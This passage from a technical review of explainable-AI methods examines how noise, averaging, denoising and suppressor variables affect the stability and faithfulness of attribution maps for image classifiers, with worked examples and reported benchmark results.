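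All the experiments used networks trained from scratch on small datasets, so the effect on large pretrained models is unknown. Training for flatness corrects the model rather than the data, so it cannot stabilize the saliency maps of a classifier already in use.

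## Explaining averaged or denoised copies of an image

A team that cannot retrain its classifier can still change the images it gives the explanation method. It can average the explanation maps of many noisy copies of a photograph, or clean the photograph before explaining it. The noise at issue is still measurement error in the pixel values.

### SmoothGrad

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that much of the speckle in saliency maps comes from "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives". They moved a photograph a very short way towards a noisy copy of itself and plotted the derivatives for one pixel. The derivatives fluctuated widely, although all the images looked the same to a person and the network classified each one correctly. They reasoned that an average of the derivatives over nearby images should be more informative than their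 value at a single image.

Their method has three steps:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score for the noisy copy.
3. Repeat with fresh noise until there are $n$ gradients, and average them.

$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla S(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

SmoothGrad needs access to gradients and takes $n$ times as long as computing a single map. Smilkov and colleagues found that the maps looked best with $\sigma$ at 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. For pixel values from 0 to 255, that is a $\sigma$ of about 26 to 51, which gives a photograph heavy grain. They judged the results by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps looked consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient or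 integrated gradients.

The maximum of two inputs, whose gradient flips from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ between the nearby points $(1.00,\,0.99)$ and $(0.99,\,1.00)$, shows what the averaging does. Each noisy copy has the gradient $(1,0)$ if its first input is the larger one and $(0,1)$ if not. The average score of the first input is therefore the probability that it is the larger:

$$P(x_1+\varepsilon_1>x_2+\varepsilon_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

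where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.1$ this gives about $(0.53,\,0.47)$ at one point and $(0.47,\,0.53)$ at the other. The local Lipschitz constant, which had no upper limit for the plain gradient, is now at most $0.56/\sigma$, or 5.6.

Those scores assume infinitely many copies. With 50 copies, the first input's score varies like the share of heads in 50 tosses of a nearly fair coin, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The two exact scores differ by only 0.06, so random sampling can affect the map more than the change in the input does. Quadrupling the number of copies halves this standard deviation.

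### The gradient of another function

The average of the gradients is itself a gradient, but of a different function:

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla S(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\nabla S_\sigma(x),\qquad S_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E\big[S(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

Here $S_\sigma$ is the class score averaged over noisy versions of the image, which differs from the score the model outputs. For example, the maximum of $(1.00,\,0.99)$ is 1.00, but its smoothed version is about 1.05, because the larger of two noisy numbers is, on average, higher than the larger of the original two.

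The main objection to SmoothGrad is that its map describes $S_\sigma$, not the deployed model. At $(1.00,\,0.99)$, raising the second input by 0.005 has no effect on the maximum, yet SmoothGrad gives that input a score of 0.47. SmoothGrad does better overall for larger changes. Raising the second input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.09, and lowering it by 0.1 does nothing. The plain gradient predicts no change in either case, while SmoothGrad predicts a rise and a fall of 0.047. SmoothGrad's total squared error over the two changes is about half the gradient's. An average over noisy copies is therefore a reasonable guide to how the model responds to changes about as large as the noise, but a poor one for much smaller changes.

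A hospital that knew how much its scanner's readings vary could set $\sigma$ to match, and the averaged map would then describe the model's behaviour over scans the machine might have produced. Smilkov and colleagues chose the usual 10–20% based on how the maps looked rather than on measured variation, and they acknowledged that the speckle they were removing might accurately reflect how the network makes decisions.

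Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested whether smoothing could mislead people. They used a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one, trained to withstand adversarial changes to its input. The two classifiers are quite different, with ImageNet accuracies of 75.59% and 56.25%. On 1,735 photographs that both classified correctly, the researchers compared the standard network's SmoothGrad map with the robust network's plain gradient, using structural similarity, a score that compares local patterns in two images. As the number of noisy copies rose from 0 to 800, the similarity grew by a factor of up to about 1.4. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, also raised the average similarity, from 0.239 to 0.377.

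The two maps could have become more similar without highlighting the same evidence, because removing speckle from one map makes it look more like any other speckle-free map. Their similarity is also still low, at 0.377. Smoothing hides a real difference between the networks. When Bansal and colleagues added noise to the photographs, the robust classifiers' gradients stayed about 36 times more similar, by rank correlation, than the standard classifiers' gradients. An engineer who looks only at smoothed maps could miss that one network is fragile.

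The smoothed maps also need more copies to stabilize than their appearance suggests. Increasing the number of copies from 50 to 800 changed the standard network's maps over five times as much per pixel as the robust network's, even where the maps looked stable.

### Noise that stays within range

SmoothGrad's noise pushes many bright pixels above the maximum valid value and many dark ones below the minimum. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) added noise at 20% of the pixel range to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range. Averaging more copies does not help, because the average converges on a value that includes the network's responses to these invalid images. Zhou and colleagues blame these responses for the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps after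 the average has converged.

Their correction, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise width, according to how close the pixel is to a limit:

$$\sigma_i=\frac{\min\big(|x_i-x_{\min}|,\ |x_i-x_{\max}|\big)}{\sqrt2\ \mathrm{erfinv}\!\big(\tfrac{1+c}{2}\big)}$$

Here erfinv is the inverse of the error function, and $c$ is a confidence level. At the recommended $c=0.95$, the divisor is 2.24. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 gets noise of 0.22, slightly more than SmoothGrad's 0.2. A pixel at 0.9 gets only 0.045, so about 1% of its noisy copies exceed the maximum of 1, compared with 31% under SmoothGrad. A pure white or pure black pixel gets no noise.

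Adding less noise also smooths the gradients less. If the inputs of the maximum cannot exceed 1, AdaptGrad adds nothing to the input at 1.00 and noise of 0.0045 to the one at 0.99. The resulting maps are about $(0.99,\,0.01)$ and $(0.01,\,0.99)$, nearly as far apart as the plain gradients. If the upper limit is 2, the same two points get about $(0.51,\,0.49)$ and $(0.49,\,0.51)$. The stability of an AdaptGrad map therefore depends on how bright or dark the important pixels are. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, because the noise has to be symmetrical, the nearer limit determines its width even when there is plenty of room on the other side, so some of the original gradient noise may remain.

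AdaptGrad's measured gains are small. Sparseness, which is higher when a map stands out clearly against its background, was 0.542 for the plain gradient on the VGG16 classifier, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.561 for AdaptGrad. On ResNet50 the three values were 0.563, 0.554 and 0.566. In the example images, AdaptGrad's maps show finer detail, such as the features of a fox's face. But a sparser map is not necessarily more stable or faithful, and the ImageNet comparison measured only sparseness and the maps' information content.

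### Counting copies instead of averaging them

An average conceals how much the copies disagree. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) accounts for this disagreement with a method called MeTFA (median test for feature attribution). MeTFA makes noisy copies of the image, explains each with any attribution method, and tests for each pixel whether the median score is above a threshold. With the default of ten copies, a pixel counts as significantly important only if its score is above the threshold in at least nine. If the median were at or below the threshold, the pixel would have at most an even chance of scoring above it in each copy, so the probability of it doing so in nine or more would be at most 11/1,024, or about 1%. For eight or more, the probability could be as high as 5.5%, slightly above the usual 5% significance level.

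MeTFA also produces a smoothed map. For each pixel, it averages the second-lowest through eighth-lowest of the ten scores, so one extreme copy has little influence.

MeTFA's test shows the uncertainty at the kink of the maximum more clearly than SmoothGrad does. Each copy's gradient is $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ with nearly equal probability, so nine of ten copies almost never agree and MeTFA leaves both inputs undecided. The medians are no steadier than the plain gradient. The first input scores 1 in 53% of copies at one point and in 47% at the other, so its exact median still jumps from 1 to 0.

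Gan and colleagues measured instability as the standard deviation of the scores when they added noise to the image. They used 100 photographs and RISE, a black-box method that hides random parts of an image and records the effect on the output. MeTFA reduced the instability from 0.116 to about 0.05, whether or not the test used the same type of noise as the method. But RISE is itself random, and averaging ten independent runs on one unchanged image would reduce the standard deviation from that randomness by a factor of about 3.2. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the extra computation rather than the median. MeTFA also tests every pixel separately to make its significance map, so an error rate of 1% could mark about 500 pixels as significant by chance in a photograph of 50,000.

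### Certified pixels

None of these methods can rule out that a cleverly chosen change will still move the map. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee for individual pixels. Randomised smoothing is an existing technique for protecting a classifier's predictions, in which the classifier votes on many noisy copies of its input. Anani and colleagues apply it to attribution maps:

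1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, with $\sigma=0.15$, and compute an attribution map for each.
2. In each map, label the top K% of pixels 1 and the rest 0.
3. For each pixel, test whether one of the labels has a probability above $\tau=0.75$. If so, certify that label. If not, abstain.

A certified pixel keeps its majority label for every change to the image whose length is below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)=0.15\times0.674\approx0.10$$

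Length here means the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The formula works because moving the image only shifts the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. For any network, a shift of length $d$ can lower a label's probability from $\tau$ to no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)-d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $R$. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence because the votes come from a sample.

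For the maximum, with the top half of the inputs labelled 1, the procedure abstains at both example points. Ignoring sampling error, it certifies the larger input only when the two inputs differ by more than 0.143. A point with exactly that difference lies 0.10 from the kink, so the certified radius here is as large as possible.

A radius of 0.10 is tiny for an image. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels to one pixel, or of 8 levels to each of 1,000 pixels. A radius of 0.10 allows a tenth of that, about 25 levels in one pixel or less than one level in each of 1,000. Changing every value in a full-sized colour photograph by one brightness level produces a shift with a length of about 1.5, which is 15 times the radius. The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues, which changed every value by up to 8 levels,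 could reach a length of about 12. Still, the certificate covers even the worst possible change within its radius.

The certified map shows only whether each pixel is robustly in the top K%, robustly outside it, or uncertain, so it loses detail about how important each pixel is. Overlaying the maps for several values of K restores a rough ranking. For most methods that work back from the output to individual pixels, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, almost no pixels were certified on ResNet-18. Many more were certified for RISE and for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers by fixed rules. Most methods also had more certified pixels when Anani and colleagues computed the map at the network's last spatial layer and enlarged it, which gives a coarse picture with soft edges.

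A map can have a high certification rate and still be uninformative. At the last layer of ResNet-18, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest rates because they produced almost the same grid pattern for every image. Anani and colleagues showed this with composites of four photographs from different classes. A good map for one class should highlight the matching quarter, but these two methods placed their certified pixels no better than chance. Removing those pixels still made the network's confidence fall steeply, which would normally count as evidence of faithfulness, but the researchers attribute the fall to the grid-shaped holes left in the image. RISE and LRP had the best balance of certification, location and faithfulness.

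### Denoised Diffusion Smoothing

Even when every pixel in a noisy copy is in range, the copy is still grainy, unlike the photographs in the training data. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, therefore remove the noise from each copy before passing it to the network. Their method, Denoised Diffusion Smoothing (DDS), uses a diffusion model, which is a network trained to turn noise into images in many small steps. Such a model can also remove noise from an existing image.

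DDS first adds Gaussian noise to the image, by default with a standard deviation of 8 brightness levels. It then has to tell the diffusion model how noisy the picture is. At step $t$ of its training, a diffusion model sees images shrunk by a factor $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ with noise of variance $1-\alpha_t$, so DDS picks the step at which

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

and scales the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. For the default noise that is step 45. The diffusion model removes the noise, the vision transformer processes the result, and an attribution method produces the map. DDS can repeat this with fresh noise and average the maps.

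Hu and colleagues call a transformer treated this way "faithful", by which they mean that the top-k entries of its attention vector and its predicted probabilities stay mostly the same for every image within a distance $R$ of the original. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, who tried to reproduce the work, object to the name because both conditions concern stability, and would rather call the result a robust transformer.

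The main experiment attacked photographs with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value and then explained the predictions. ImageNet has a subset of 4,276 images in which people have outlined the main object, and the researchers scored each map by how well it matched the outline. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on the correct side. Mean IoU divides the overlap between map and outline by their combined area, averaged over object and background. Mean average precision (mAP) does not depend on a cut-off. The table gives the scores for the standard vision transformer, ViT, with the original figure first and the reproduction second:

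| Attribution method, under attack | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.82 / 0.78 |
| Attention rollout | 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.84 / 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.86 / 0.72 |
| LRP | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.88 / 0.64 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.52 | 0.90 / 0.82 |
| Transformer Attribution with DDS | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.65 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.85 |

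The reproduction also found a benefit from DDS. For Transformer Attribution, which combines gradients with relevance scores, the original gain was 0.03 on every measure, and the reproduction found gains of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.03. In the reproduction, the attack lowered the method's mean IoU from 0.62 to 0.52, and DDS raised it to 0.58.

The other figures agree less well. The original scores for LRP were far higher than the reproduced ones, and in the reproduction LRP fell from second place among the five undefended methods to last on two of the three measures. Kurek and colleagues also point out that the original scores follow a fixed pattern: each method scores exactly 0.02 above the next, and Transformer Attribution scores exactly 0.03 below its version with DDS. The scores for a second transformer, DeiT, are exactly 0.01 higher throughout, and those for a third, Swin, are 0.02 higher. Across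 three datasets, only two entries break this pattern, apart from classification accuracy, where the steps between methods are 0.01. The reproduced scores show no such pattern. The original team told Kurek and colleagues about newer code but did not supply it, so they had to work from an outdated demonstration notebook, and the cause of the differences remains unknown.

Hu and colleagues present DDS as an add-on for any method of producing maps, but the reproduction only partly supported this. On ViT, all six methods tested improved or stayed level. On DeiT, Transformer Attribution's mean IoU rose from 0.46 to 0.60, but raw attention fell from 0.44 to 0.38, and rollout and LRP each lost 0.01. Kurek and colleagues suggest that DDS may help most with methods that use gradients, though rollout, which does not use them, improved from 0.52 to 0.58 on ViT.

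DDS is also slow. Hu and colleagues report that denoising an image once takes 0.32 seconds, which they call quite fast. But they give 100,000 repetitions as an example, which would take about nine hours for a single image. Kurek and colleagues used only two copies per image, and a run over the 4,276 images still took 10 hours instead of 57 minutes.

### What a denoiser removes and adds

In the original experiments, denoising helped more than adding noise. One test removed the pixels the map ranked highest and measured the network's remaining accuracy, so a lower score is better. The score was 38.1 with neither step, 21.4 with noise alone, 18.5 with denoising alone and 15.3 with both. Since denoising improves the score so much, it matters whether the denoiser preserves the evidence the network used.

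A denoiser has to guess which variations are noise, and it guesses from its training images. Take a detail one pixel wide, whose contrast with its surroundings has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ across the training images. If the contrast is normally distributed, the best estimate from a noisy reading $y$ is

$$\hat x=m+\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(y-m)$$

With $s=2$ and noise of 8 levels, the fraction is 0.06. Suppose that training images usually have nothing at this spot, so $m=0$, but the scan being explained has a speck with a contrast of 10. The denoised scan will show an average contrast of 0.6 there, so the speck almost disappears. Now suppose that training images usually have a mark there, with $m=10$, and this scan has none. The denoiser will add one with a contrast of 9.4. Denoising can therefore remove real evidence or add false evidence, and these errors are largest where an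 image differs most from the training images. Larger details are safer because they span many pixels. For a patch of 100 pixels, the noise in the average is 0.8 levels and the fraction rises to 0.86.

A diffusion model captures far more about images than this formula does, but it involves the same trade-off between removing noise and keeping detail. An attack that changes each pixel by up to 8 levels adds a pattern of faint, fine detail. DDS helps by removing that pattern, but it is likely to also remove real details that are equally faint and unusual. A model trained on everyday photographs, like the one in these experiments, would do poorly at separating the specks that matter in an X-ray from those that don't.

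The mathematical guarantee offers no protection here because it holds for any denoiser. Its proof uses the fact that processing two noisy images in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart. A denoiser that returned the same photograph for every input would satisfy both conditions, and every map would be identical. Kurek and colleagues also could not verify two of the theorems as published. One needed only a strict inequality in place of a weak one, but the other needed a different bound.

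The outline scores would not reveal the problem either, because a map scores higher for covering the object whether or not the network relied on it. If a classifier recognised ships by a faint watermark, a denoiser that removed the watermark could improve the score while hiding the flaw an auditor was looking for.

How serious this is depends on whether the prediction also uses the cleaned image. Hu and colleagues use the cleaned image for both the prediction and the explanation, so the map explains the decision that the user receives. But the denoiser and the transformer now produce that decision together, and the map covers only the transformer's part. If a bank or hospital keeps its existing classifier and cleans images only for the explanation, the map describes a prediction that the classifier never made.

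An analyst can check for problems by running the classifier on both versions of the image and displaying the difference between them. A large change in the class score means the denoiser removed or added something the network responds to. An unchanged score is less conclusive, because the same score can be based on different evidence, as happens with the maximum.

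## Noise that a correct model has learned to cancel

Averaging and denoising address noise that disturbs the model. A model can also learn to cancel noise by using one feature (a suppressor variable) to subtract the noise (a distractor signal) from another. Its predictions may then be perfect and its attributions completely stable, but a reader who takes the highest-scoring features as evidence about the target will be wrong.

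### Two sensors

The standard example comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One sensor records a brain signal $s$ mixed with a strong distractor $d$, such as the heartbeat. A second sensor records only the distractor:

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

The difference $x_1-x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly, so the perfect linear model has weights $(1,-1)$. Both weights are the same size, although the second sensor by itself carries no information about $s$. Including it still improves the predictions. If $s$ has variance 1 and $d$ has variance 4, the first sensor alone explains only 20% of the variance in $s$, while the two together explain all of it.

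A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes of brain activity differ only in the first channel. The class label has a correlation of 0.83 with the first channel and 0.04 with the second. The best possible classifier raises the correlation to 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. A surgeon who read these weights as a map of a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

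### From weights to patterns

Weights describe how to compute the model's output, $\hat s=w^\top x$, from the sensors. Haufe and colleagues look instead for a pattern $a$ that describes how strongly the output appears in each sensor:

$$x=a\,\hat s+\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the part of the readings that does not correlate with the output. If every variable has an average of zero, multiplying both sides by $\hat s$ and averaging over the records removes $\varepsilon$ and leaves $\mathrm{Cov}(x,\hat s)=a\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$. Because $\hat s=w^\top x$, the left side equals $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The pattern is therefore

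$$a=\frac{\Sigma w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}$$

For the two sensors, with variances of 1 for $s$ and 4 for $d$,

$$\Sigma w=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The output has variance 1, so the pattern is $(1,0)$ and the suppressor receives zero attribution. The classifier with weights in the ratio 1 to 2 also has a pattern proportional to $(1,0)$.

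The correction doesn't change the model. It needs only the model's weights and a set of records, and its accuracy depends on those records. In a sample of 100, $s$ and $d$ will correlate slightly by chance, and the second sensor's score will typically be off by about 0.2 from its correct value of zero. When data are scarce or very noisy, Haufe and colleagues suggest estimating the pattern by regression, with a penalty that pushes small entries to zero.

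Neuroimaging researchers use the correction. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, for example, applies it to linear classifiers trained on the connections between brain regions. Related covariance corrections exist for concept directions in language models.

### Which methods credit the suppressor

Reading weights is an old habit, but newer attribution methods have the same problem. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, proved this for a task with two features, where only the first depends on the class. The noise in the features has standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$. The best possible classifier then has weights in the ratio

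$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

so it uses the suppressor whenever the noise is correlated. Wilming and colleagues worked out what each method returns for this classifier. The gradient, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations all involve the suppressor. Their published formula for integrated gradients contains squared feature values, which cannot be right for a linear model, but the correct score, the weight times the distance from the baseline, is also non-zero.

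In the two-sensor model, suppose that $s$ and $d$ are normally distributed around zero, and that in one record $s=1$ and $d=2$. The sensors then read 3 and 2, and the model outputs 1.

| Method | First sensor | Second sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients (zero baseline), or SHAP with independent features | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley values with conditional expectations | 0.8 | 0.2 |
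| Permutation importance: rise in squared error after shuffling one sensor's readings across all records | 10 | 8 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Using conditional expectations avoids SHAP's assumption that features are independent, but the suppressor still receives credit. Once we know the first reading is 3, the second reading shows how much of that 3 is distractor, and the Shapley formula gives it credit for that information.

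The methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero all use the correlations in the training data. Besides the pattern, they include M-plots, which show the model's average output at each value of one feature, and FIRM, which measures how much that average varies. In the two-sensor example, the average output is the same at every value of $x_2$. Shapley values can also be zero for the suppressor if they divide up the variance explained by one trained model. If the analyst trains a new model for each subset of features, the suppressor gets credit again.

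The proof covers only a linear problem with a pure suppressor. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors may also carry a little of the signal. They add that it is unclear what score such a feature should get.

### Patterns inside neural networks

Each unit in a neural network has its own weight vector. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) showed that common rules for passing relevance back through a network make hidden assumptions about noise. One rule, equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, assumes that the data contain no noise. Another assumes that the signal lies in the direction of the weights. The paper's alternative learns the signal's direction by regressing each unit's inputs on its output, as in the pattern correction.

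They tested the rules on handwritten digits with increasing amounts of added noise. The rule that assumes clean data gave crisp maps without noise, but its maps deteriorated quickly as noise increased, while those from the learned directions changed much less. Because the added noise was independent from pixel to pixel, no pixel could be used to subtract another's noise, so the experiment tested stability more than suppressors.

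*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) developed the idea into two methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. For a linear unit with output $y=w^\top x$, both methods use the same pattern as before, $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)/\mathrm{Var}(y)$. A ReLU unit's weights need to cancel distractors only when the unit is active. The methods therefore estimate one pattern from the inputs that activate the unit and another from those that do not.

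PatternNet works back from the output as the gradient does, but replaces each unit's weights with the active pattern. It shows the signal that the network detected. PatternAttribution replaces each weight with the weight times the pattern, and shows how much each part of the signal contributed. For the two sensors, both methods give $(1,0)$. They need the network's weights and activations as well as training data, so they are not model-agnostic.

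On the VGG-16 classifier, Kindermans and colleagues measured how much information about a unit's output remained after they subtracted the estimated signal from its input. In the higher layers, the weights removed hardly more of this information than random directions did, while the learned patterns removed much more. They also replaced image patches with their average colour, starting with the highest-scoring patches. The network's confidence fell fastest when the scores came from patterns that distinguish active from inactive units. The simple linear pattern did worse than the uncorrected rules, so it matters how the method treats the ReLU.

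*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* tested many explanation methods on small artificial images. The signal affected the two left corners, and the distractor affected the two upper ones. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation rated the corner with only the distractor as more important than the corner with only the signal. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfectly separating relevant from irrelevant pixels scores 1, LIME levelled off at about 0.6, while the linear pattern and PatternNet came close to 1. But PatternNet's maps for individual images closely matched its average map and barely resembled the images. This does no harm when the signal is always in the same place, but it is a serious weakness when the relevant features differ between inputs.

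### Shapes on a noisy background

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) introduced a harder test. Its images measure 64 by 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four blocks, on a noisy background. The classifier usually has to tell a T from an L. In the linear task, each shape has a fixed position, and in the rigid task, it can appear anywhere in any of four rotations. In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether both differ from it in the same direction. A fourth task multiplies the shape and the background instead of adding them.

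In one version, the background noise is independent at every pixel. In another, the researchers blur it, so neighbouring pixels fluctuate together. A background pixel next to the T still carries no information about the class, but it acts as a suppressor because the model can use it to estimate the noise inside the T and subtract it.

Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods on three kinds of classifier. In most cases, blurred noise made the attributions worse at locating the shapes. With blurred backgrounds in the rigid and XOR tasks, a Laplace filter, which only detects edges and doesn't use the classifier, beat nearly every method. PatternNet did well on the linear task but generalised poorly to most of the others, especially when the shapes moved. It was the best method on XOR, where both shapes were in every image and it could therefore reproduce them.

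Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried to remove the suppressors from the data. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes features uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. They applied five whitening or related techniques to 8-by-8-pixel images with blurred backgrounds, and trained new classifiers on the transformed images. On average, three closely related transformations raised the attribution scores almost to the level seen with independent noise. The other two helped less, and the gains varied with the attribution method and the classifier.

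Whitening mixes a suppressor with other features rather than simply deleting it, as the two sensors show. Symmetric whitening, which changes the features as little as possible, turns the second sensor's feature into about $0.97x_2-0.55x_1$. The perfect model's weights become $(0.83,-0.55)$. The second weight is now smaller in magnitude than the first, and it is no longer misleading about its own feature, because that feature contains some of $s$. But if a map shows the score at the second sensor's position, a reader will still conclude that this sensor measures $s$.

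Cholesky whitening processes the features in order and removes from each what the earlier ones explain, so its results depend heavily on that order. The suppressor gets a weight of zero if whitening starts with $x_2$, but twice the weight of the informative sensor if it starts with $x_1$. Whitening before training also produces a new model, so it does not help with one already in use.

### PatternLocal

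PatternLocal, the method Gjølbye and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the pattern correction to one prediction at a time and leaves the model unchanged. It has four steps:

1. If the input has many features, simplify it, for example by grouping pixels into patches called superpixels.
2. Fit a linear surrogate with weights $w$ around the explained input $x_\star$, using LIME, KernelSHAP or the gradient.
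3. Take real training records, simplify them in the same way, and give each a weight $\Pi$ that is larger the closer it lies to $x_\star$. Compute the surrogate's output $\tilde y=w^\top x$ for each record.
4. Regress each feature on $\tilde y$, counting nearby records more heavily. The slope is the feature's score:

$$a_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\Pi(x_j,\tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}_\Pi(\tilde y)+\lambda}$$

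The subscript $\Pi$ means that the covariance and variance use the weights from step 3, and $\lambda$ penalises large scores. The last step uses real data even when LIME fits the surrogate to artificial samples. With LIME or KernelSHAP, the method needs only the model's outputs and the training records, but using the gradient as a surrogate also requires access to gradients.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with a small XOR problem. Two signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a distractor $d$ are independent, and

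$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d,\qquad y=\mathrm{sign}(s_1s_2)$$

A pattern computed over the whole dataset does not help here, because none of the three features correlates with $s_1s_2$. The ideal classifier computes $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, which equals $s_1s_2$, and takes the sign. The gradient of this product is $(s_2,\,s_1,\,s_1-s_2)$. At an input with $s_1=1$ and $s_2=-1$, the gradient is $(-1,1,2)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ gets the largest weight.

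The linear surrogate at that input is $-x_1+x_2+2x_3$, which equals $s_2-s_1$ in terms of the hidden signals because the distractor cancels. Since $x_3$ does not covary with this output, its score is zero, and the pattern is proportional to $(-1,1,0)$. In a simulation with 2,500 records, LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient all assigned $x_3$ substantial importance, while PatternLocal assigned it almost none.

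### The correction fades in small neighbourhoods

The published derivation of that zero uses the ordinary covariances of the whole dataset, but the method requires covariances that give nearby records more weight. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, tests whether this changes the result.

Take the two sensors again, with normally distributed signals, and weight the records with a Gaussian kernel of width $h$, $\exp(-\|x-x_\star\|^2/2h^2)$. Multiplying this kernel by the data's normal distribution gives another normal distribution, with covariance

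$$\Sigma_h=\left(\Sigma^{-1}+\frac{1}{h^2}I\right)^{-1}$$

wherever $x_\star$ lies. The pattern $\Sigma_h w$ is proportional to $(h^2+4,\,-4)$. Relative to the first sensor's score, the size of the suppressor's score is therefore

$$\frac{4}{4+h^2}$$

The ratio of the suppressor's score to the first sensor's is about 0.04 at $h=10$, 0.8 at $h=1$ and almost 1 at $h=0.1$. The correction fades as the explanation becomes more local, until PatternLocal returns the uncorrected weights. The ratio falls to a tenth at a kernel width of 6, which is three times the standard deviation of the distractor.

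This happens because the kernel is round. The correction relies on the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which makes the cloud of records long and narrow. A small round neighbourhood cuts out a piece of the cloud that is about equally wide in every direction, so the sensors hardly correlate inside it and multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix only rescales them.

The XOR example has the same problem. With a distractor variance of 1 and the input used above, the suppressor's score is about 2% of $x_1$'s at $h=10$. The two scores are equal at $h=1$, and in very small neighbourhoods the suppressor's score is twice $x_1$'s.

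These figures assume that the analyst first subtracts the neighbourhood's weighted averages from the features and the surrogate's output. This matters because the regression that Gjølbye and colleagues write down has no intercept. Without the subtraction, the scores in a tiny neighbourhood approach the feature values divided by the surrogate's output. The record with readings of 3 and 2 would get scores of 3 and 2, which don't measure relevance.

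The published derivation justifies a slightly different procedure, which uses a local surrogate but computes covariances from the whole dataset. This procedure assigns the suppressor exactly zero in both examples. Another option is to measure distance relative to the data's covariance, so that the neighbourhood has the same elongated shape as the data cloud. For normally distributed data, the pattern then stays correct at any neighbourhood width. Both changes assume that the noise has the same structure everywhere. If it differs between regions, an analyst needs local covariances, so neighbourhoods must be small compared with the regions but large compared with the noise.

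### Results on shapes and artificial lesions

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on the linear, rigid and XOR tasks of XAI-TRIS. Their main measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the credit in a map would have to move to reach the true shape, divided by the largest distance in the image. They also report the share of credit that falls outside the shape, and lower values are better on both measures.

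PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the XOR and rigid tasks, except on the rigid task with blurred noise, where two edge filters, Sobel and Laplace, matched or beat it. Sharp-edged shapes on a smooth background are ideal for an edge filter. These filters ignore the classifier, so their success also shows that a method can score well on this benchmark by finding the shape, without explaining the model. In a separate XOR test, PatternLocal stayed stable as blurred noise gradually replaced independent noise, while every other method got worse.

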